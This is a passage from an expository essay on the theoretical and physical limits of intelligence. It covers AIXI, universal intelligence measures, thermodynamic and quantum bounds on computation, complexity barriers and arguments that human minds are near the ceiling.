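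These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves say we should regard them as unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. One proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine with a short interpreter, but someone has to choose the standard. The proposal also would not exclude much. For example, if the tiny reward in the dogmatic prior is a thousandth, the rigged machine needs at most ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines by how easily each machine can imitate the others, but the calculation has no stable solution.

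Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. An agent called BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. But it has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because every policy is optimal once the agent's actions no longer affect its rewards.

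The 2007 expectation may still be right for machines that most people would call simple, because the proofs do not rule it out. But the theoretical maximum is well defined only once someone has chosen the machine, much as a claim of superintelligence needs a stated reference group.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by the quality of decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for giving simpler environments more weight.

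### An upper bound that nothing can reach

No computer can run AIXI. Calculating its weights would require a general method for finding the shortest program that produces a given output, and no such method exists, partly because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever stop. Even approximating AIXI is hard. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is not "limit computable", which means that no program can keep revising its guesses about what AIXI would do and be sure of eventually settling on the right answer. A version that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward is limit computable, but there may be no way to know when the guesses have settled.

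AIXI's incomputability matters less for an upper bound than it would for a design. Leike and Hutter showed that the scores of computable agents approach AIXI's as a limit, just as 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on approach 1. Their proof uses an agent that has memorised what AIXI would do in its first *k* steps, for every possible history. If *k* is large enough, later rewards barely affect the score. Such an agent exists mathematically, but nobody could build it. With ten possible signals at each step, there are 10^50 possible histories after fifty steps, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth.

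Practical approximations of AIXI also exist and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force ones need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal step in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues see some resemblance to AIXI in large language models, since training a model to predict vast amounts of text can be viewed as a limited approximation of universal prediction. AIXI's other component is explicit planning, and they leave open how far present systems achieve it. They call the argument that current methods could get close to the ideal incomplete and inconclusive.

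### An agent outside its own world

AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so it cannot consider the possibility that the world contains AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not imagine that the game is simulating the player. A real agent is part of the world, so somebody could switch off its computer or rewrite its program. AIXI has no way to represent such an event.

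AIXI has the same problem with other agents like itself. If two AIXIs meet, each one's true environment contains the other, and neither has that environment among its hypotheses. The theorem that guarantees AIXI's predictions will become accurate then no longer applies. This is a serious gap in a theory of the highest possible intelligence, because the theory does not cover how two such intelligences would deal with each other.

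The most direct fix is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same method as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call this variant "joint AIXI" and found that it can fail in a trivial environment. In their example, the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and the environment returns the same digit as the reward. A person would spot this rule in seconds, but for some sequences of actions the predictor never reliably learns it. These sequences are uncomputable and chosen to make the predictor fail, so joint AIXI might never produce one in practice. A standard adjustment to the probabilities also solves the problem for environments that involve no chance.

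A more thorough repair uses a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. It avoids paradoxes by answering at random in certain cases. Reflective AIXI, which has such an oracle, can include other reflective AIXIs among its hypotheses. A version of the oracle is limit-computable, which Wyeth and Hutter count strongly in its favour.

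*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents with beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself, so they have to learn about their own behaviour as well as their surroundings. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each copy gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A conventional ideal agent defects, but an embedded agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, and so it can cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether that is rational, so once agents are part of the world, it is no longer obvious what a perfect agent would do, even with unlimited computing power.

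The new theory only partly answers the objection. Its ideal agents are still uncomputable, and their predictions of each other are consistent only because they all use the same oracle, whose answers are made consistent in advance. Meulemans and colleagues also leave open how an agent could safely modify its own program or goals.

### Whether all computable worlds matter

An agent could have a high Legg-Hutter score and still be of little use on Earth. The score gives the most weight to environments with the shortest programs, and most of these would look to us like abstract puzzles. People care about worlds that contain gravity, weather and other people. An agent able to learn in a vast range of environments should be able to learn in ours too, but it might learn slowly, and an agent with better assumptions about our world might stay well ahead of it for a long time.

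Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the score to tasks of present and future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. A less strict approach is to choose a reference machine on which the worlds that matter to us have short programs. This makes some use of the fact that the choice of machine is arbitrary, but the score then partly reflects the judgement of whoever chose the machine.

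### Placing a human on the scale

Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but did not know how they would do in more complex ones. Much of the human brain is specialised for signals from the eyes, ears and other senses, and most computable environments do not produce signals like these. They thought people might score no higher than some learning algorithms.

An early experiment seemed to bear this out. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes a simplified test, based on a universal distribution of environments, that researchers gave to humans and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns by trial and error how much reward each action brings. The humans did no better than the algorithm. Because the researchers did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, they doubted that the test put people and machines on a common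 scale, and they suspected that the universal distribution was one reason for the poor human results.

A better test would face several obstacles. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that the score is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Any real test can use only a finite sample of environments. How it presents them also matters, because a pattern that is obvious in coloured shapes may be almost invisible in a string of digits. For a fair comparison, AIXI would also need training data that includes decades of human experience and arguably whatever evolution has built into the brain.

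Even on a perfect test, a person's score would still depend on the choice of reference machine. If a person's choices follow some computable rule, Leike and Hutter's result implies that there is a reference machine on which that person scores within a thousandth of the maximum. On another, the same person scores close to zero, because that machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment where the first button they press leads to zero reward forever. Without an agreed way to choose the machine, the Legg-Hutter score cannot measure how close humans are to the theoretical maximum.

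### A definition with no ceiling

A rival definition avoids environments and rewards altogether. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of its full description:

intelligence density = log₂(*N*) / *C*

*N* is the number of outputs and *C* is the description length in bits. Outputs are independent if knowing one does not help predict another. The formula separates memorising from what Choi calls knowing. A table of 1,024 answers of 10 bits each has a density of 10/10,240, or about 0.001, and larger tables have lower densities. A program for long multiplication stays the same length however long the numbers are, so its density grows without limit as they get longer.

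Choi's measure therefore has no ceiling, but a high value need not mean much. Multiplication alone can make the density go to infinity. On a fixed task the density is finite, but it favours compact systems. An XOR gate, a tiny circuit that detects whether two bits differ, has a density of 0.25, which is higher than a human brain's on any fixed task because the brain takes about 10^14 bits to describe. Choi compares density to temperature, since a small flame is hotter than a large room but contains far less heat. To compare two systems that both generalise, Choi looks instead at how fast the number of outputs grows as the range of tasks widens. This can show which system is ahead, but not how far either is from a maximum, because the definition doesn't set one.

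## Limits set by physics, computation and prediction

The definition of AIXI sets no limit on the energy or time it uses to choose each action. A real mind has a certain mass, size and power, and physicists can use these to calculate the most information it could store and process. These limits on computation constrain the physical maximum of intelligence but don't determine it, because nobody knows how intelligent the best possible program would be with a given amount of computation.

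### Landauer's cost of erasing a bit

To erase a bit, a computer sets it to 0 whatever it held before, so that a stored 0 and a stored 1 end up the same. The basic laws of physics never merge two different states of an isolated system into one. The difference must therefore persist somewhere outside the bit, and it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the smallest possible amount:

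heat per erased bit = k_B × T × ln 2

T is the temperature in kelvin and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^(−23) joules per kelvin. At body temperature (310 kelvin), erasing a bit takes at least 3×10^(−21) joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would be enough to erase about 7×10^21 bits a second at that minimum.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd stresses that the unavoidable heat comes from losing information, not from computing as such. A NOT operation swaps 0 and 1, so the output always reveals the input, and in principle it need not release any heat. An AND operation gives 0 for three of the four possible pairs of inputs, so a 0 does not reveal which pair went in. The mathematician John von Neumann had guessed that every logical operation must dissipate k_B T ln 2 of energy, but in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer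 could do any calculation with reversible operations alone. Even a reversible computer would make errors, though, and removing them means erasing information, which releases heat.

In *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, Li (2026) divides an agent's power by Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit, and treats the result as a hard limit on how fast the agent can process information. That minimum doesn't apply to reversible steps, so the result limits only how fast the agent can erase information.

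### How much computing a brain does

Researchers usually express the brain's computing power in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation adds or multiplies two numbers. Neurons do not do this kind of arithmetic, so every estimate has to convert neural activity into equivalent operations, and researchers differ in what they count.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four estimation methods. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, which published the report, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses the same figure. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) cites estimates from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s and uses 10^16, but notes that the question has no canonical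 answer.

Other methods give results well outside that range. *More than MACs* (2025) counts synaptic operations, one for each signal that crosses a connection between neurons, and estimates 3.5 to 35 trillion a second per watt, or 7×10^13 to 7×10^14 a second for a 20-watt brain. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6×10^16 to 1.72×10^18 by one method and 6.24×10^18 by another. The first method assumes that every neuron fires as often as its recovery time permits, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. Most neurons fire far less often, so the result is better read as an upper limit on the brain's capacity than as an estimate of its actual activity.

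The highest of these figures is nearly 90,000 times the lowest. They differ partly because they assume different goals, and matching what a brain can do may take much less computing than simulating how the brain does it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates that simulating a human brain would take a large cluster of processors, but one within the scale of the largest AI systems. One human-scale model used 14,000 graphics processors.

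The ratio of the 7×10^21 erasures to Carlsmith's 10^15 operations, about seven million, does not measure how far the brain falls short of the Landauer limit, because an erasure and an arithmetic operation are different units. Adding two 32-bit numbers and keeping only the sum turns 64 bits into 32, so it erases about 32 bits. An ordinary chip erases many more, because it builds the addition out of many small steps like AND. A reversible circuit that kept enough of the input to undo the addition would erase none.

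If we assume, purely for illustration, that each operation in the brain loses 32 bits, the Landauer cost at body temperature comes out as follows:

| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Landauer minimum | Brain's 20 watts as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic operations, low end | 7×10^13 | 0.007 milliwatts | 3,000,000 |
| Enough to match performance | 10^15 | 0.09 milliwatts | 210,000 |
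| Middle of the range in the literature | 10^16 | 0.9 milliwatts | 21,000 |
| Highest estimate | 6.24×10^18 | 590 milliwatts | 34 |

The brain therefore uses between 34 and three million times the minimum energy, though this range rests on an assumption that could be badly wrong. Much of the excess goes to moving signals. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts communication at about 95% of the energy that neurons use. Most current chips are less efficient than the brain. Of 170 AI processors in a survey that *More than MACs* cites, the majority do fewer operations per watt than even the low estimate for the brain.

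### The Sun's whole output

The Sun gives off 3.8×10^26 watts, enough to erase about 1.3×10^47 bits a second at body temperature. That is 1.9×10^25 times as many as the brain's 20 watts would allow.

A machine that used all this power would also have to get rid of it as heat. A surface at 310 kelvin radiates at most about 520 watts per square metre, so the machine would need an outer shell with a radius 1.6 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, a little beyond the orbit of Mars. Each erasure would take less energy at a lower temperature, so at 31 kelvin the same power would allow ten times as many. But each square metre would radiate only a ten-thousandth as much heat, so the shell would have to be a hundred times wider.

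Power is also the basis of the best-known ranking of civilisations. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev divided them into three types, which people now usually describe as using the power of a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is the power used, in watts. Type I corresponds to 10^16 watts and Type II to 10^26. Humanity uses roughly 2×10^13 watts, which gives a K of about 0.73, and a civilisation that used the Sun's whole output would reach 2.06. The scale measures energy use, not intelligence, so if everybody replaced their old light bulbs with LEDs, K would fall slightly while human intelligence stayed the same. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* measures computation instead, in "brain-equivalents" of 10^16 FLOP/s. It does not claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce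 a human mind.

### Operations and storage per kilogram

Reversible computing avoids Landauer's limit, but quantum mechanics limits how fast any operation can happen. In the 1960s the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed that a mass *m* could process at most *mc*²/*h* bits a second, where *c* is the speed of light and *h* is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, the maximum is 1.36×10^50 bits a second. Lloyd notes that other physicists criticised Bremermann for misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time in his derivation.

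Lloyd's limit uses a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. To flip a bit, the system that stores it must move to a new state that a measurement could distinguish from the old one. Margolus and Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least a time of *h*/4E to make such a change, so it can perform at most 4E/*h* operations a second. For one kilogram, with E = *mc*², the limit is 5.4×10^50 operations a second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among more components does not raise the limit, because each component runs proportionally slower.

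Quantum computers reach the limit if we count only the energy that drives their operations, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025). But nearly all of a real computer's energy is in the mass of its atoms, where it does no computing. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre, would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations, correcting those errors would take 4×10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10^40 operations a second, still 10^25 times Carlsmith's figure for the brain.

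The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on storage. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħ*c* ln 2) bits

where ħ is *h*/2π. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this comes to about 1.6×10^42 bits. Lloyd estimates that radiation with the same energy and volume would hold only about 2×10^31 bits. A black hole does reach the Bekenstein bound, but one with a mass of a kilogram would be so small that the bound itself falls to 3.8×10^16 bits. The human cortex has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. At a few bits each they would store something like 10^15 bits, so the black hole would hold only a few dozen times as much as a brain.

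Gravity also affects how computing power grows with size. A region with too much energy collapses into a black hole, and the most energy a sphere can hold without collapsing is proportional to its radius, not its volume. *Physical limits on information processing* concludes that the maximum rate of operations grows only with the cube root of volume, so a device with eight times the volume could be at most twice as fast. This matters only near the density at which collapse occurs, and with ordinary matter, building a second computer next to the first could double the rate.

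### A large mind is slow to consult itself

Two computers can form one mind only if they communicate, and no signal travels faster than light. Light takes 43 milliseconds to travel the width of the Earth. In the brain, a nerve signal takes between about 1.5 and 150 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, depending on the type of fibre, so signals could cross a planet-sized computer about as quickly as they cross a human brain. A signal would take 27 minutes to cross the shell around the Sun, and about 100,000 years to cross a mind that filled the galaxy.

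The delay matters more for a machine with fast parts. A neuron can fire only a few times, if at all, while a signal crosses the brain. A chip that takes a billion steps a second would take 43 million steps while a signal crossed the Earth. Lloyd measures how far a computer has to work in parallel by dividing the time a signal takes to cross it by the time it takes to flip a bit. This ratio is about ten billion for the ultimate laptop, which is only ten centimetres wide. *Covariant versions of Margolus-Levitin Theorem* (2008) shows that a computer that obeys the Bekenstein bound can't do all its operations one after another.

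A very large mind would have to let its parts think separately and send each other summaries, so at some size it would resemble a scattered community more than a person. It would be best at work that can be divided. On a long chain of reasoning where each step depends on the previous one, it might do no better than a compact machine with a tiny fraction of its power.

### Why more computation is not equally more intelligence

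The Sun's power could support 1.9×10^25 times as many erasures as the brain's, but that would not make a Sun-powered machine 1.9×10^25 times as intelligent. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so a program that examines every possible continuation needs about 35 times as much computing to look one move further ahead. Multiplying its computing by 1.9×10^25 would let it look only about 16 moves further, eight for each player, though that would still be a huge advantage in chess.

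Better programs avoid most of the work of brute-force search. Genewein and colleagues observe that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every non-toy domain, including chess, and that the breakthroughs have come from searching more cleverly. The computing needed to train a program to recognise images as well as AlexNet, a 2012 system, has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, ten years of better methods would be equivalent to a 59,000-fold increase in hardware. A figure in FLOP/s is therefore a poor guide to ability unless we also know what program is running.

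In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) defines intelligence as useful work towards a goal per unit of information irreversibly processed. If two machines achieve the same result, the one that discards less information is more intelligent. This reverses the usual assumption that more processing means greater intelligence. The proposal is speculative, and it could rank an efficient thermostat above a mathematician, which most people would hesitate to accept.

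### Problems that more hardware does not solve

Some problems have no general method of solution, however fast the computer. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a tester always gave the correct answer. Someone could then write a program that runs the tester on the program's own code. If the tester predicts that the program will stop, the program runs forever, and if the tester predicts that it will run forever, it stops. The tester is wrong either way, so no perfect tester can exist.

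Kurt Gödel proved a related result about mathematics in 1931. Any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Neither result gives humans an advantage over machines, since mathematicians have no infallible method of testing programs either. Particular cases can still be solved, and programmers routinely prove that specific programs stop.

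Other problems are solvable in principle but may take too long. In 3-SAT, the task is to find settings for *n* true-or-false switches that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. A proposed answer is quick to check, but trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* attempts, or about 3×10^120 for 400 switches. *Computational capacity of the universe*, also by Lloyd, estimates that all the matter in the observable universe could have performed about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. A superintelligence with no better method could therefore not have tried every combination of 400 switches, even if it had used the whole universe as its computer.

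The P versus NP problem is whether there is always a much quicker way. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than *n*^*k*, where *n* is the size of the input and *k* is a constant. NP is the set of problems whose solutions it can check in such a time (*Transformation*, Quanta Magazine). Most researchers think that some problems are in NP but not in P, though the question was still open as of 3 December 2026. In a blog post, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) said he was 96% confident that P and NP differ.

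Researchers had also long relied on a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It holds that satisfiability problems like 3-SAT take exponential time in the worst case (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. An internal research version of Anthropic's AI model Claude found the core algorithm without human input. The hypothesis was therefore never a limit on a superintelligence, even while researchers relied on it.

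The refutation may have no practical use. OpenAI announced its own algorithm that month, and *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) calculates how large an input must be before this algorithm is faster than trying every combination. The fastest version still tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 switches and conditions. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to help.

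Mathematicians have proved other limits. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that two classes of problem, VP and VNP, are different. One consequence concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from an *n* by *n* table of numbers. The size of any circuit that computes the permanent in general, using only addition and multiplication, must grow faster than any fixed power of *n*. Aaronson explains that the proven minimum is less than exponential, while the best known method takes about 2^*n* steps. An ASI might close some of that gap, but it could not find a circuit smaller than the proven minimum.

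Genewein and colleagues emphasise that worst-case limits of this kind often don't matter in practice, because they concern exact answers for the hardest inputs. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve satisfiability problems with hundreds of thousands of true-or-false variables, since real designs have regularities that a program can exploit. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is at least as hard as anything in NP, yet in 2006 researchers found a tour of 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. Haulage companies can also do well with a route that is 1% too long. Even if P and NP were proved to differ, a superintelligence could still solve many hard problems.

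### Prediction, evidence and waiting

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring everything a thousand times more accurately would then keep the forecast useful for only about 20 days longer, because a thousandfold increase in error takes about ten doublings. A further thousandfold improvement would add only another 20 days. The atmosphere is harder to forecast than this, because errors in its smallest eddies double much faster than errors in its large weather systems. Meteorologists commonly put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks.

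Chaotic systems still have some predictable features. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Oslo on a particular day three years from now, but January will almost certainly be colder than July. Li points out that physicists can predict how a gas will expand without tracking individual molecules, and argues that intelligence depends on finding stable patterns of this kind. Acting within a chaotic system also requires less foresight than predicting it. A pilot flies through turbulent air by correcting the aircraft's course several times a second, without forecasting the turbulence, and a faster mind could correct sooner. Other minds may be harder to deal with than weather, because they can change their plans in response to a prediction.

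Missing observations are a stricter limit, because thought cannot replace evidence that nobody has. The Greek poet Sappho filled several scrolls, but most of the text is lost. A superintelligence could propose more plausible words for the gaps than any classicist, and some might be right. But if two different lines fit the metre, the grammar and everything known about her equally well, it could only guess between them. It would know what evidence to look for, and might design a better way to read a charred papyrus, but someone would still have to find a papyrus containing the missing line to settle the question.

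Collecting new evidence can take a long time. A trial of whether a drug taken at 40 prevents dementia at 75 lasts 35 years if the researchers wait for the outcome itself. Speeding up the rest of the work has limited value:

overall speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

Here *w* is the fraction of the original time spent waiting and *s* is how many times faster the thinking becomes. If waiting takes a fifth of the original time, a mind that thinks a million times faster finishes the project only nearly five times as fast. A better mind could reduce the waiting by choosing more informative experiments, running many at once or finding an early sign of the disease in the blood. It could also replace some experiments with simulations if they were accurate enough, although large simulations take time too.

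The same kind of delay affects machines that improve machines. Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time, which ranges from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a successor to the light-based process that prints today's most advanced chips. If AI systems could not shorten the generation time below some minimum, each system would still make the next one better, but capability could not grow to infinity in a finite time. This would limit how fast AI improves, but not necessarily how capable it eventually becomes.

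### Ceilings below the highest one

Ord lists several levels at which an AI system's intelligence might stop rising. The highest is set by the limits of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could lose an unfair game. For example, the best possible chess player would presumably lose to a competent opponent after giving up a queen and both rooks.

A tighter upper bound is the most intelligence that a given stock of resources can support. A mind that used all of the galaxy's stars, of which there are about 200 billion, might be more intelligent than one that used only the Sun. Reaching that level would take a very long time, because a civilisation can only spread slowly.

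Particular designs have lower limits of their own. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows for the same resources, just as biology limits what a brain made of neurons can do. The best possible neural network may likewise produce much less intelligence from a given amount of computing than some other kind of program would. Training data could also limit a system. People have never written down much of what they know about riding a bicycle or calming a frightened horse, so a system that learned only from text could be brilliant and still lack such skills. Progress might also stall before reaching any of these limits, either because the AI system that began the process had some weakness or because each new system was larger and more complicated than the last, until further improvement became too difficult.

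Ord warns that an intelligence explosion might level off well below the highest of these ceilings. If it did, two explosions that began with different designs could end at different levels, and either resulting machine might still make mistakes that a perfect reasoner would not. Discussions of an intelligence explosion sometimes assume instead that it would end only at the highest ceiling, and so treat the resulting machine as perfectly rational or even omniscient.

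## Arguments that human minds are already near the limit

Some writers think the best human minds are already close to one of these limits. On this view, anything that far surpassed them would do so through speed, memory or numbers rather than better thinking.

### A ball that is already round

Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes a 2026 post by François Chollet, who objects to treating intelligence as a quantity like height, which can always increase. Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares improving it to "making the ball rounder", where more work makes little difference once the ball is nearly round.

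The argument has four premises. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns experience into skill. That efficiency has a maximum, and humans are close to it. Finally, people can get most of the other advantages of machines, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, from tools like notebooks and databases.

The first premise comes from Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. In simplified form, the paper's measure is:

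intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the learner has already met, and priors are what the learner knew at the start. If one student reaches a given standard of Portuguese after 200 hours of lessons and another takes 600, the first is more intelligent, unless she already spoke Spanish. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) objects that efficiency has other aspects, such as the amount of computing. A learner might need very few examples but take a century to think about each one. Gurevich also notes that the formal measure has no theorems, so it doesn't show how close people are to the maximum.

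The second premise is reasonable, because AIXI's method of prediction sets a minimum for the data any learner needs. The third is much less secure. Towell accepts it, partly because people score about 85% on ARC, a set of puzzles Chollet designed to test this kind of efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid into the second. Someone who finds the rule from three pairs can't be far from the smallest possible number of examples, since nobody could find it from none. But that person also brings an understanding of objects, counting and symmetry, which Chollet's formula includes too. A twenty-year-old has been awake for more than 100,000 hours and has a genome of about 750 megabytes, some unknown part of which helps with learning. Nobody has calculated how little of this an ideal learner would need, so the claim that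 human minds are "nearly round" is a guess.

Efficiency also varies with the problem. Chollet's 2019 paper notes that people are very good at finding a short route through a scatter of dots but poor at finding the longest one, although the two tasks are mathematically similar. Towell makes a broader claim using the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats any other on average if all possible problems count equally. Towell concludes that human minds are near the limit only on the kinds of problems that evolution tested. The theorem is weak support for this, and weaker than the dots example, because nearly all the problems it averages over have no pattern at all. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written by Yudkowsky, made the same point against Chollet, who had used the theorem in an earlier essay.

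Towell objects mainly to the fourth premise, arguing that a notebook stores facts but does not increase the number of things a person can consider together, which Towell puts at about seven. A list of 500 variables contains about 1.5×10^15 groups of seven, and inspecting them at one per second would take 47 million years. Towell adds that a pattern involving all 500 variables at once would be invisible even with perfect notes. That last claim goes too far. A child with a pencil can find out whether a row of 500 ones and zeros contains an even number of ones by ticking off the ones, even though the answer depends on every digit and no seven digits give any clue to it. Paper lets a small working memory deal with large structures, but only slowly. When a tool also supplies the speed, as AlphaFold does for protein structures, the tool is doing much of the thinking. Crediting all of that thinking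 to the human comes close to saying that people can match an ASI by building one.

Many people share Chollet's objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity like height, including some who expect superintelligence. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that intelligence is not a simple scalar but maintains that there are levels AI has not reached. Among people, a single number works fairly well. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, so either score accounts for about half the variation in the other. The correlation need not hold for machines. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep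 combining superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others. But even if no single number measures intelligence, another mind could still be far ahead of us in most abilities, so the objection does not show that humans are near the limit.

In a 2017 essay, as described in Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026), Chollet argued that a mind has to develop together with a body and an environment, and that the environment puts a hard limit on individual intelligence. The post treats this as a recipe for building better minds, since engineers can give a machine sensors, a laboratory and other machines to work with. Chimpanzees and early humans also shared a continent without ending up equally intelligent, so an environment doesn't fix one level of intelligence for everything that lives in it.

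### A simulation that flattens near the top

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tried to calculate what extra intelligence is worth. In Luuk's simulation, an agent makes progress by testing hypotheses, most of which are useless. Its intelligence, β, is a number between 0 and 1. With probability β it picks the most productive hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is:

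β + (1 − β) × *r*

Luuk ran six scenarios, which differed in how slow the tests were, how many hypotheses were useless and how much the agent knew at the start. A perfect agent was only 1.02 to 1.12 times as fast as an agent with β = 0.9, which Luuk labels superintelligent.

Most of this follows from the scale. Because β cannot exceed 1, a perfect agent's chance of a good pick is at most about 1.11 times (1/0.9) that of an agent at 0.9, so the simulation could hardly have produced a large gap between them. The simulation also doesn't put people near the top. Luuk gives a "regular" agent a β of 0.1, and in the scenario with fast tests and no safeguards, that agent took 90.3 units of time to finish and the perfect one took 9.4. By these labels, an ordinary mind takes nearly ten times as long as the best possible one, but the labels are arbitrary, since nobody has measured β in a person.

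The model also assumes that every test takes a fixed time and settles one hypothesis. A farmer who wants to know whether a new seed, a new fertiliser and deeper ploughing are worthwhile can try all eight combinations on different plots and have three answers after one season. An agent in the simulation would need three seasons. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out better instruments, which could speed up later tests, but points out that people would have to test the instruments too. The perfect agent also chooses only from a list of hypotheses it is given. It never thinks of new ones, which is where an exceptional scientist might have the greatest advantage.

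### Equal reach at unequal speed

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that any mind can understand. He starts from the fact that a universal computer, with enough time and memory, can do any calculation that another computer can. As far as physicists know, it can also simulate any physical object, including a brain. Deutsch holds that people are also universal in their ability to create explanations, so in principle they can understand anything that can be explained. An alien or a machine might think faster or remember more, but in his view we could make up the difference with computers.

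Universality in the computing sense is a low bar. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, designed in the 1830s, would have met it with enough memory, and so does a modern spreadsheet. The argument therefore depends on the claim about explanations, and the evidence for that claim is mostly people's continued success in finding them. A possible counterexample would be an explanation with a million parts that make sense only together. Someone could check every step and still not see why the conclusion was true, much as a clerk can follow the rules of a calculation without knowing what it is for.

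Even if Deutsch is right, minds with equal reach can differ enormously in practice. A processor that performs 10^15 operations a second does in one second what would take a person, at one operation a second, 32 million years. Errors are easier to overcome than this gap in speed. Someone who makes one mistake in every thousand steps has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000 steps without any. If two other people check each step independently, and each misses only one mistake in a thousand, the chance that any mistake survives falls to 1 in 100,000. But checking triples the labour, so people gain accuracy by using more of their already limited time.

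A commenter on the blog post *How Smart Are Humans?* argues that language may make a mind "cognitively complete", able to represent anything and draw any inference, while its intelligence still depends on speed and memory. The commenter imagines a genius running 10,000 times faster on 10,000 times as many processors, which is equivalent to 10,000 geniuses who each do ten years of thinking in under nine hours. On problems that don't require slow experiments, such a system could probably meet the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for an ASI, although no idea it had would be beyond a human in principle. Deutsch's claim therefore doesn't rule out speed or collective superintelligence. It doesn't fully rule out quality superintelligence either, because two minds that could both reach an idea might differ greatly in how many mistakes they made on the way.

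### Reality as a game of checkers

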